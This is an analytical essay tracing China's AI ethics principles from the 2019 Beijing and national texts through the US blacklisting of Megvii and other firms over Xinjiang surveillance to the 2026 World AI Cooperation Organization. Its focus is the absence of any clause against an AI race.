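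Officials treated the principles as China's position. In October 2019 the vice-minister of science, Li Meng, told a conference that setting up the committee and issuing the principles showed China's basic attitude to developing responsible AI, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). In 2021 the German think tank MERICS called the principles the most official formulation of China's approach to AI ethics so far, in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. No ministry had spoken of the Beijing text in this way, so what the committee included or left out mattered more.

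In *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020), Xue said that more AI firms had issued internal policies based on the principles. He did not name these firms in the report, and he added that firms still needed to collect less user data.

### The two texts compared

The table sets each national principle beside the Beijing principles closest to it.

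| National principle | Closest Beijing principles | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmony and friendliness | Do Good; For Humanity | Adds human-machine harmony and "societal security"; drops dignity, freedom and autonomy |
| 2. Fairness and justice | Be Ethical | Aims to eliminate bias, not just reduce it |
| 3. Inclusivity and sharing | Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share; Education and Training | Adds competition and green development; drops open platforms |
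| 4. Respect for privacy | Informed-consent | Lets people revoke consent without waiting for something unexpected to happen |
| 5. Safety and controllability | Control Risks; Be Ethical | Adds a capacity to assess the safety of AI |
| 6. Shared responsibility | Be Responsible; Use Wisely and Properly | Adds a system of accountability and a duty to obey the law |
| 7. Open collaboration | Harmony and Cooperation | Adds respect for each country's practices; drops the race |
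| 8. Agile governance | Adaptation and Moderation; Long-term Planning | Replaces AGI and superintelligence with "increasingly advanced AI" |

The national principles do not include the Beijing AI Principles' caution about jobs or their call for detailed guidelines in particular fields. The national principles are somewhat stricter on privacy and accountability.

Harmony rose from the twelfth Beijing principle to the first national one, but with a narrower meaning. In the Beijing text it shared a heading with cooperation between organisations and regions, so it could apply to rivals. The committee used the word only for "human-machine harmony", which concerns people and their technology. This is close to the subject of Zeng's 2018 principles, though his phrase "optimizing symbiosis" is missing. At the launch, Zeng told Liu that many companies took a human-centric approach, while China wanted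 to promote harmony "between the human and ecology". But the clause on harmony does not mention ecology, and its stated goal, the common well-being of humanity, is human-centred.

The same clause prohibits the "malicious application" of AI. "Malicious" here describes a use of AI, and the typical wrongdoer is someone who gets hold of a finished system, whereas the Beijing text applied the word to a race, in which the wrongdoers would be developers or perhaps governments. A laboratory that skips its tests to beat a rival is therefore not misusing AI in this sense.

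### Competition and cooperation

"Open and orderly competition" refers to competition between companies in a market. The phrase comes straight after a call to avoid data and platform monopolies, in a passage on sharing the benefits of AI. This context does not support the conclusion that the committee replaced a warning against racing with encouragement to compete. The official English version on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website translates the phrase as "open and fair competition". "Orderly" was also a stock word. The industry alliance's draft Joint Pledge, published two weeks earlier, expressed hope for a "fair and orderly development environment", in New America's translation.

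The two texts may be closer in Chinese than in English. If the Chinese version of the Beijing clause opposes malicious competition, as seems likely, then orderly competition is nearly the same rule stated positively. A Chinese reader could therefore have found the texts consistent, even though a norm seems to have been dropped in the English versions. The clauses still differ in scope, because the Beijing clause is in a passage on global governance.

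The seventh national principle is the real successor to the race clause. The committee kept the call for cooperation across disciplines, domains and regions, and added cooperation across borders. It replaced the Beijing sentence's reference to the race with coordination between governments, companies, researchers and the public. It then called for international dialogue and, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices for AI governance", for a broad consensus on an international framework, standards and norms.

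In some ways this is more practical than the Beijing wording, because it refers to countries, and standards and norms are easier to recognise than a "governance ecosystem". The condition about respect is also defensible, because states rarely accept common rules that treat their own as worthless, and a consensus among different systems matches the classical idea of harmony.

The condition is a serious limit on race avoidance, though. In Chinese it is a *qianti* (前提), a premise that must hold before the rest applies. If one country required months of testing before the release of a powerful model and another required none, a common safety standard would have to change the second country's practice, but that country could object that its practice was owed full respect. The Chinese covers only how countries govern AI, but the official English version asks for respect for "the principles and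 practices of AI development", which could also cover how fast they build it.

### "Increasingly advanced AI"

In the eighth principle, the committee calls for continued research into the risks of *geng gaoji rengong zhineng* (更高级人工智能), literally "more advanced AI". New America translates this as "increasingly advanced AI", and the official English version uses "higher level of AI". Either phrase could include superintelligence, but it could equally mean products released the following year. The national text does not explicitly express concern about AGI.

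The duty did not become weaker. The Beijing drafters wrote that research on long-term risks "should be encouraged", while the committee asked for continuing research and forecasting so that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity. (New America translates this as "beneficial to society", but the Chinese word is *renlei*, humanity.) Zeng drew attention to this passage at the launch, according to China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, so he evidently thought his long-term concerns had survived.

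Not everyone on the committee shared those concerns. In China Daily's *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (2019), Li Renhan said that AI "is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that regulation should leave "room for exploration and growth". A member with that view could accept research on "more advanced AI" more easily than a clause on superintelligence. The wording looks like an ordinary compromise, though no one on the committee seems to have described it as one.

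### Why there is no race clause

The length of the national principles does little to explain why they omit the Beijing text's phrase "avoid malicious AI race". There are eight national principles and fifteen Beijing ones, but the English texts are similar in length, at roughly 600 and 700 words. The committee had room for the four-word phrase, since it included environmental protection, science education and seven kinds of organisation that should cooperate.

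The Beijing text and the committee's principles were both addressed partly to foreigners, so a difference in readership probably does not explain why only the first has a clause on racing. Zeng presented the Beijing text as an invitation to foreigners, who would recognise such a clause. An official English version of the committee's principles came out on the day of their launch, and its translator turned a general phrase about sustainable development into a reference to the UN's goals, which the Chinese does not mention. At the launch, Xue denied that China's AI had grown quickly because of lax regulation, a charge more common abroad than at home. Zeng told China Daily that the world needed "a global collaborative mechanism" for AI and that China had to be part of the conversation.

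State priorities clearly affected what the committee put in. Its third principle calls for green, coordinated and shared development, three of the five "development concepts" that Xi Jinping set out in 2015. The respect for each country's practices is familiar from Chinese diplomacy. State priorities may also have affected what the committee left out. It answered to an office tasked with promoting a plan for "first-mover advantage", and officials there might have taken a warning about a race as criticism of the plan. But the same ministry backed the academy that had released the Beijing text, and a clause against only "malicious" racing would probably not have embarrassed anyone.

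The remaining possibility is that the clause was never in the draft. Seven people with different interests had to agree on a text and then take comments on it, a process that favours familiar subjects. Privacy, fairness and safety appear in nearly every list of principles, while race avoidance appears in very few. On this view, the Beijing text is the exception, and it probably includes a race clause because Zeng was its lead drafter, whereas here he was only one of seven members.

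The drafting record could show why the principles lack a race-avoidance clause. If an early version contained one and a ministry had it removed, state priorities would explain the omission. Committee drafting would be enough to explain it if no version ever contained the clause. The submissions from Kai-Fu Lee and others would show whether anyone had asked for one. None of these documents appears to be public, and the members' reported remarks at the launch concern deepfakes, privacy and the training of engineers, not racing. Ordinary drafting is the better guess for now, mainly because it doesn't require assuming a hidden decision.

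### What the official terms mean

MERICS read the first principle more sceptically. It argued that "human rights" there does not imply liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" means stability and puts collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, above individual freedom. It added that "human-machine harmony", read together with the 2017 plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI.

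The conclusion about human rights holds, but the phrase "human rights" comes from the translators. The committee wrote *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), "the rights and interests of humanity", rather than *renquan* (人权), the usual term for human rights. New America and the official translator both chose "human rights" in 2019, so foreign readers saw a commitment that was not in the Chinese text. The Chinese text of the government's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* repeats the committee's words, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official English version translates them as "the rights and interests of humanity".

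MERICS's reading of "societal security" is harder to test, because the committee did not define the term and *anquan* would also cover protection from accidents and crime. But the privacy clause gives that reading some support. It opposes the theft and "other illegal collection" of personal information, but not lawful collection by the state. MERICS found the same pattern in China's data rules, which restricted companies but left the government almost unrestrained.

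MERICS's reading of harmony is the weakest of the three, and MERICS offered it only as a possibility. The evidence comes from a different document by a different body. Zeng was writing about harmony between humans and AI before the committee existed, and MERICS itself traced his principles to Chinese philosophy and warned against treating all academic work as state-driven. Officials might still use the phrase for purposes Zeng didn't intend. A case of an official citing human-machine harmony to justify a monitoring system would be better evidence, but MERICS didn't give one.

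### The Ethical Norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee issued Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence to "refine and implement" the 2019 principles. Its 25 articles cover management, research and development, supply, and use. The English text in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has no clause on racing, although the document had plenty of room for one and Zeng had still been a committee member that summer. Article 9 repeats the call for exchange across disciplines, regions and borders. Article 14 covers market competition and says firms must not use monopolies to disrupt it or infringe one another's intellectual property.

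The closest provision to race avoidance is in article 5, on management, which the committee defined to include strategic planning and resource allocation. People doing this work should not "rush for quick success and instant benefits". This norm against haste applies to government planners, unlike the Asilomar clause on racing. But planners are expected to be patient individually, and the norm does not mention rivals, so, as in the two-developer game, it is hardest to follow during a race.

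Other things missing in 2019 returned. Article 7 protects "privacy, freedom, dignity, safety and other rights". Two separate translations of article 3 mention human rights alongside fundamental human interests, which suggests that the Chinese text used the ordinary term for human rights this time. Superintelligence is still absent, and even the phrase "increasingly advanced AI" is gone. Article 3 keeps human-machine harmony but also requires that people be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. The committee also advised readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks", which recalls Li Renhan's remark at the 2019 launch.

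Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS told the South China Morning Post (*Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*) that the 2021 ethical norms were the Chinese government's first specification on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only high-level principles. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishments. Article 15 forbids firms to sell AI products that fail quality standards. Inspections and fines could have made cutting corners less profitable, but the committee had no power to impose either.

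Other bodies later set firmer procedures. On 3 April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures for the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). The measures build on a system in which institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing their own work, so the first people to judge whether a laboratory is moving too fast would usually work for that laboratory.

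## The blacklisting of Chinese AI companies, October 2019

On 7 October 2019, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. One of them was Megvii, whose chief executive, Yin Qi, sat on the expert committee that had issued the national principles less than four months earlier.

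The episode shows that Chinese texts promising respect for rights and dignity had not stopped companies from selling surveillance tools to the police. It also shows that calls for cooperation in Chinese and Western texts had not stopped the US and Chinese governments from treating AI as a contest.

### What the Entity List does

Twenty of the 28 organisations were police bodies in Xinjiang, and the other eight were companies. Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu were AI firms, and iFlytek made voice recognition software, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. The remaining four were the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the data forensics company Meiya Pico, and Yixin, a smaller technology firm.

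The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to supply the 28 listed entities with items covered by US export regulations, even if the items were already abroad. The bureau would presume denial for nearly all items, with a few exceptions such as medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents. The rule cut the companies off from high-powered chips made by Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm unless Washington approved the sale, according to Reuters' *Goldman evaluating role in China's Megvii IPO after US blacklist*.

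The stated reason was that the police bodies were carrying out a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and that the companies were enabling it. A committee of officials from several departments made the decision. It needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company was involved, and the published rule does not describe what each company had sold. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies over alleged human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control.

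### Megvii's code and its customers

Megvii is the best test of the principles because it had so many ties to them. It had its own code, and Yin sat on the national committee. According to MERICS, the company was also a founding member of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which released the Beijing AI Principles. In August 2019 Megvii told investors that its ethics committee would brief the board and that employees could report abuses to the committee in confidence. "These are real policies, not mere words," Yin wrote in the prospectus, as Dai reported.

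Megvii's prospectus named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the ethics committee. But he told IPVM, the surveillance industry publication that published *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), that he had declined the invitation later in 2019, "before that committee was ever assembled". MERICS could not tell what the committee had changed, if anything.

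Megvii depended heavily on public authorities for revenue. Products for public safety and traffic management brought in 73 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Megvii Tech eyes Hong Kong IPO valued at $1bn*, up from about 27 percent in 2016, according to the investment news service AVCJ. Not all of this came from surveillance, since it included traffic work for cities. But Megvii's clients included police bureaus in more than 260 cities, where its software had led to some 10,000 arrests, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Quartz.

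Very little in Megvii's code ruled out this business. The company promised not to "weaponize" its technologies, but a camera network is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. It promised human oversight, and MERICS found that even in Xinjiang, people still decided whom to designate as a terrorist. It promised to protect the personal information of "end users", which in a police system most naturally means the officers, not the people they film. The fairness clause was about reducing bias, but a program that picked out Uyghur faces with perfect accuracy would have no bias of that kind and would be more dangerous than an inaccurate one.

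The human rights promise that Megvii required of its customers was no obstacle either. A police bureau in Xinjiang could have signed it, because its government denied any violations there. If the customer was a contractor building a system for the police, the promise might not have applied to the police.

The public evidence against Megvii itself was mixed in 2019. In May, Human Rights Watch reported that a police app used in Xinjiang contained Megvii's face recognition. It corrected this in June, according to Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*. The code in the app was "inoperable", and Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in making it. Human Rights Watch stood by the thrust of its report and said its recommendations applied to any company supplying public security technology in Xinjiang, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report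 Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*.

Stronger evidence appeared in December 2020, when IPVM found a confidential report on Huawei's website about a test dated January 2018. Huawei had run Megvii's software on its own equipment and checked dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which the software passed. Huawei replied that this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii said its products were not designed to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. The test took place eighteen months before Megvii published its code, so it does not prove that the company violated it. But the alert is a good example of a product that a serious code would have needed to prohibit by name.

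### The replies

Megvii said there were "no grounds" for the listing and that it reflected "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". Fortune (2019) reported that the company had earned around 1 percent of its 2018 revenue of 1.4 billion yuan from projects in Xinjiang, or about 14 million yuan ($2 million), and nothing there in the first half of 2019. These figures are reasonable evidence that Megvii did not depend on Xinjiang for revenue, but they do not show whether it enabled abuses there, which depends on what it sold and to whom.

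Other companies also appealed to ethics. SenseTime said it had been "actively developing" an AI code of ethics. Yitu said that innovation should "empower all mankind", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting as foreign ministry says 'stay tuned'*. Hikvision argued that the listing would hamper efforts by global companies to improve human rights. Yitu's reply is worded like a common-good norm, and is so general that it could accompany almost any product, including one that identifies people who have good reason to fear it.

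The Chinese government rejected the charge. Geng Shuang, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the United States was using human rights as an excuse to interfere in China's internal affairs, and described the policies in Xinjiang as lawful measures against terrorism and extremism. In the English transcript, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2019* (2019), he accuses Washington of a "malicious intention" to impede those measures. The Chinese word translated as "malicious" may not be the one used in the Beijing AI Principles, but the accusation shows how readily a government attributes malice to a rival.

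In the commerce ministry's reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US inclusion of 28 Chinese entities in 'Entity List'* (2019), a spokesperson said that people of all ethnic groups in Xinjiang "live in harmony" and that there had been no terrorist attacks for three years. MERICS estimated that at least a million Muslims were in detention camps there. The spokesperson's use of "harmony" is much closer to the censors' sense of the word than to the one Yan Ying illustrated with soup.

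### Why the principles did not restrain sales

The simplest explanation is that the state was both the main customer and the authority that would have had to enforce the principles. According to MERICS, several video surveillance projects across China required suppliers to be able to detect Uyghurs. A company that refused would have lost the contract to a competitor. This resembles the two-developer game, except that here the buyer was asking developers to cut corners. Fines would normally be the remedy, but the state was unlikely to fine a company for meeting the state's own specification.

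Larger companies had further reasons to comply. According to Roberts and colleagues, the national champions received preferential treatment in bidding for contracts, easier finance and sometimes protected market share in return for pursuing the government's aims. MERICS thought that companies had limited ability to push back and that many did not seem troubled by work for the police.

Whether this counts as decoupling, the adoption of a norm in words alone, depends on what the words meant. MERICS argued that China's leaders saw no contradiction. They put security and stability before individual rights, so they saw using AI against people they regarded as a terrorist threat as compatible with protecting the majority from harm. If the national principles never covered such people, officials did not depart from them. That defence may work for the national text, which refers vaguely to "societal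 security". It is much weaker for the Beijing AI Principles, which asked for respect for human dignity, freedom and rights and said AI should not be used to harm human beings. It does not work for Megvii's promise to investors, because the company wrote of human rights without excluding anyone.

MERICS found a large gap between China's principles and the laws, standards and company procedures needed to carry them out. It called the gap "not unique to China, but particularly pronounced", because AI is so important to the Communist Party's plans for control. Few Chinese companies had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii was one of the few that had tried, despite doubts about its committee. MERICS studied only China in detail, so it didn't measure the difference from other countries, but its argument is plausible. The police are also a powerful customer in countries with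 independent courts and a free press, but people outside the government there have a better chance of stopping them.

Foreign companies were also part of the supply chain. The system in the Huawei test ran on Nvidia chips, and IPVM could not establish whether Nvidia knew about this use. Goldman Sachs was helping to arrange Megvii's share sale in Hong Kong and began to review its role only after the blacklisting. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI Giant Megvii Faces HKEX Queries on IPO Application* (2019) reported that in November the stock exchange was asking whether Megvii had properly disclosed the risks from US sanctions. The sale later fell through. The US blacklisting seems to have caused Megvii more trouble in two months than its own ethics code ever had, but the companies' commercial difficulties don't show whether it reduced surveillance in Xinjiang.

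### Principles as a first step towards law

Defenders of voluntary principles can argue that 2019 was too early to judge them. On this view, principles give officials and companies a shared vocabulary, and binding rules come later. China's 2017 plan fits this argument well, since it scheduled ethical norms first and laws later.

*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) lists later regulations on recommendation algorithms (2021), "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes (2022), and generative AI (2023). All three allow fines or other penalties, which the 2019 principles did not. Together, they require labels on synthetic content and measures against discrimination and against the exploitation of delivery drivers and online shoppers. They also help the state control political content. The earlier principles already included fairness, transparency and control.

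However, the principles did not necessarily lead to the laws that followed them. MERICS traced the first deepfake rules to public anger over ZAO, a face-swapping app released in August 2019, and noted that a lawsuit against a wildlife park in Hangzhou had made facial recognition a public issue. Qiao-Franco and van Beek likewise describe a government that introduces rules when a problem arises in practice. The government probably chose which rules to write first in response to consumer complaints, while the principles may have made those rules easier to write. By April 2025, it had still not passed a general AI law because it had more pressing economic problems.

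The argument also fails for police surveillance, the issue that led to the blacklisting. China's stricter data rules bind companies but hardly limit the police. MERICS expected the new privacy law to apply to government bodies on paper, but thought it unlikely to limit their surveillance because they could cite national security. Law can therefore narrow the gap between principle and practice for an app like ZAO without narrowing it for police surveillance.

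The three regulations cover algorithms, content and data, not the pace at which developers compete. They might still have a small indirect effect on racing, because a developer that can be fined for a careless product has less to gain from releasing it early. The closest thing to a public decision to slow down concerned self-driving cars. After fatal accidents in China and abroad, the state planning agency lowered its ambitious market-share targets for autonomous vehicles in February 2020, which MERICS took as a sign that safety had become more important. But the government changed only its own targets, without any agreement between rivals.

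More fundamentally, principles on racing may not turn into law in the same way because no legislature can bind both the United States and China. A Chinese law could make Baidu and Tencent run the same safety tests, and each would know that the other had to comply. A norm against a race between countries would need a treaty, or at least a level of trust that the events of 2019 did little to build.

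### Technological rivalry from 2019 to 2026

Washington had never endorsed the race clause in the Beijing AI Principles, so the blacklisting could not fairly be called a breach of it. The Asilomar principles, which many Americans had signed, did not ask governments to avoid a race in AI as a whole. The Beijing clause was less than five months old at the time of the blacklisting, and neither the foreign ministry's transcript nor Xinhua's report of the commerce ministry's reply mentions it. It was not addressed to anyone who could be held to it, so diplomats had little to cite.

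The blacklisting was not purely an act of rivalry either. It included twenty police bodies, none of which competed with American companies, and this supports the official explanation. Other facts suggest that competition was also a motive. The Commerce Department had already listed Huawei and several supercomputing firms that year, and it announced the new names days before a round of trade talks. The licence requirement covered nearly all American technology, so a chip for SenseTime's work on medical diagnosis needed permission just as a chip for a police camera did. The department could have had both motives, and the practical result for the Chinese companies was the same in any case.

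China's conduct also gave the United States grounds for suspicion. The 2017 plan had called for "leapfrog developments" in military capabilities, and Xi Jinping said the same year that in fierce military competition "only the innovators win", as Roberts and colleagues recorded. After the listing, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the companies would have to look for alternatives to American parts, as Huawei already had. iFlytek stressed that its core technologies were its own. Each restriction gave China another reason to become self-sufficient, and its progress could make further restrictions seem more urgent in Washington.

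By 2026 the United States was restricting computing power for Chinese companies in general. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau has expanded its chip controls intermittently since October 2022. The United States has also kept adding Chinese organisations to the Entity List, and MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, objected to one round of additions in October 2025. A rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule also extends licence requirements for these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau feared the chips might be diverted from there. In 2019 officials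 had named companies and accused them of particular abuses. The new rule instead depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the restriction by adopting a better code of ethics.

The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), justifies the rule on national security grounds and does not mention human rights. It uses "super intelligence" to mean today's AI chips and servers, much more loosely than Asilomar's clause 23 does. That clause opposed building superintelligence for the benefit of one state, whereas the bureau calls the technology American in its title.

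## China's global AI initiative and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2023 to 2026

While Washington tightened its chip controls, the Chinese government adopted in its diplomacy a promise from scientists' lists of principles, that AI would benefit all humanity. It built the Global AI Governance Initiative around this promise in October 2023. In July 2026 the promise became the stated purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international organisation in Shanghai. Neither the initiative nor the organisation's published aims include a warning against a malicious race.

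### The initiative of October 2023

The initiative is a short appeal to other governments, and much of it repeats the Chinese texts of 2019. The English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for AI that increases "the wellbeing of humanity" and helps to build "a community with a shared future for mankind". It still includes privacy, fairness and human control. The table shows what changed.

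| Subject | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | National principles, June 2019 | Global initiative, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common benefit | All mankind and the environment | Common well-being of humanity | "Wellbeing of humanity" |
| Shared future | In the preamble | In the preamble | In the preamble |
| Harmony | Under one heading with cooperation | Between humans and machines | Absent |
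| Racing | A call to avoid a "malicious AI race" | Absent | Absent |
| Advanced AI | Research on AGI and superintelligence | Research on "increasingly advanced AI" | Only a general call for human control |
| Who may develop AI | Equal opportunities for regions and industries | Coordinated and shared development | Equal rights for all countries |
| Monopolies | Over data and platforms | Over data and platforms | Over technology |
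| Other countries' rules | Absent | Full respect for their practices | The same, plus respect for sovereignty |

Most of the 2023 initiative's additions concern states. AI providers should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws", and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. A small country that depends on foreign chatbots has good reason to want such rules, but a government that bans criticism could also use them to demand that a foreign chatbot refuse to criticise it. The Beijing AI Principles had asked for respect for people's dignity, freedom and autonomy, whereas the 2023 initiative gave its new rights to states and kept privacy and protection against discrimination for individuals.

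The initiative's most important principle is that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of the country's power or system of government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar right to peaceful nuclear energy, but ties it to inspections and a duty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The initiative attaches no comparable conditions. If other countries asked a government to slow down, it could reply that they were denying it this right, and the initiative contains no answer to this. The right is therefore awkward to combine with race avoidance, although it is fair in itself and most of the countries it would help are far from developing the most advanced AI.

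The objection to monopolies also changed its target. In 2019 the drafters meant companies that hoard data or dominate platforms. In 2023 the government opposed disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries. Only states can take unilateral coercive measures, and the United States had begun restricting chip sales a year earlier. The initiative names no country, and its wording also fits the export controls China has since imposed on rare earths and other critical minerals. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the Beijing summit of May 2026, described companies caught between the two countries' controls.

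One sentence comes closer to race avoidance by calling on all countries, "especially major countries", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to the research, development and use of military AI. It is clearer than the Beijing race clause about whom it addresses, since China and the United States are plainly major countries. But it calls for each country to be prudent on its own, and proposes nothing for a government that wants to be prudent but believes its rival does not.

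### The Action Plan of July 2025

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. None of its 13 points mentions racing or competition between developers. Much of the plan is about going faster. It encourages "bold experimentation" and calls for quicker construction of data centres, networks and clean power.

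Three passages could still serve some of the purposes of a race clause:

- Point 5 recommends shared open-source platforms, partly to avoid "redundant investment and resource waste". This is an economic objection to rivals doing the same work twice.
- Point 12 suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Such platforms could help rivals to check that the other was being careful, but the plan presents them as help for developing countries.
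- Point 13 encourages AI companies from different countries to cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". Unlike Asilomar's clause 5, the plan does not present this cooperation as a way to prevent corner-cutting.

The plan also describes AI as "an international public good". Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Models that anyone may download come close to this, but computing power does not, because a chip running one user's task is unavailable for another's. China can therefore give away models at little cost and still be short of chips, as it was in 2025.

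At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). Li had read out Xi Jinping's letter on cooperation at the first of these conferences, in 2018, when he was Shanghai's Party secretary.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The total probably includes China, because Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, as a signatory, and Asia Times (2026) counted 28 partner nations. The Associated Press, however, wrote that 29 countries had signed "with China", which would make 30.

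The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan CGAIG, 2026). The United States has not joined, so China is the only one of the two leading AI countries in WAICO.

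The stated purpose of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" and its "healthy and orderly development" benefits all humanity, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). "Healthy" and "orderly" both come from the Chinese texts of 2019. Xinhua's account mentions no power to inspect laboratories, set binding standards or settle disputes. WAICO is independent of the United Nations, although the 2023 initiative had supported talks on an international institution "within the United Nations framework". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the initiative.

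Xi addressed the conference on 17 July, the first time he had attended it in person. The title of his speech, published as *Full text* (2026), refers to "a Just and Equitable System", so his theme was how AI and influence over its rules are shared. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that the first of the four combined openness with innovation-driven development. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported his saying that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" rather than any country's "solo performance". He also opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and placing one's own security above that of others.

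The symphony is an old image for harmony. In the *Zuo Zhuan*, Yan Ying compared harmony to soup and then to music, asking who could bear to listen to lutes that all played the same note. Under Xi's version, countries could develop AI in different ways, as Zeng had recommended in 2021. But unlike musicians who have agreed on a score, China and the United States have agreed on very little about how fast to develop AI or how carefully to test it.

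### A public good or a rival grouping

Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, contrasted two visions of AI in *Beyond the AI race* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026). In one, AI is a strategic asset that governments protect with export controls and alliances. In the other, it is a global public good that they share through open models, training and inclusive institutions. She placed WAICO within the second vision.

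China's offer to developing countries has some substance. Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for early weather warnings. Chinese companies also give away capable models that poorer countries could not afford to build. The training offer is modest, though. It works out to seven or eight places a year for each of the more than 130 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

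Others see WAICO as a vehicle for Chinese influence. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that it could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology," he said. In *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Vaid (2026) likewise described Xi's vision as a challenge to American dominance. DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference called the event a crucial place for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model". Such a pitch can win what Chinese officials call "discourse power", the ability to shape the concepts and rules of international debate.

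The two readings are compatible, because a country can gain influence by giving others something they want, as the United States has often done. Chinese companies also used the conference both to invite others to use their technology and to display strength. Huawei exhibited a powerful AI computing system there, and the start-up Moonshot used the occasion to release Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model.

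WAICO's effect on race avoidance depends less on whether China's motives are generous than on whether the organization can influence the leading developers. It might do so if Chinese laboratories submitted their models to safety tests that other members could examine, or if American laboratories took part in some of its work. Its published aims include nothing of this kind. Training courses and weather forecasts do not change a laboratory's incentive to release a model before it has finished testing it.

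### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Only direct talks could do that for both leading countries, and they had already begun under President Biden. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Unofficial talks had gone on for longer. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution started an expert dialogue in October 2019, the month of the blacklisting, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

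When Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society partly attributed the agreement to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. In DigiChina's forum on the summit, she wrote that Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American firms could build powerful tools for cyberattacks, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If she is right, fear of one model helped bring about an agreement that years of general principles had not produced.

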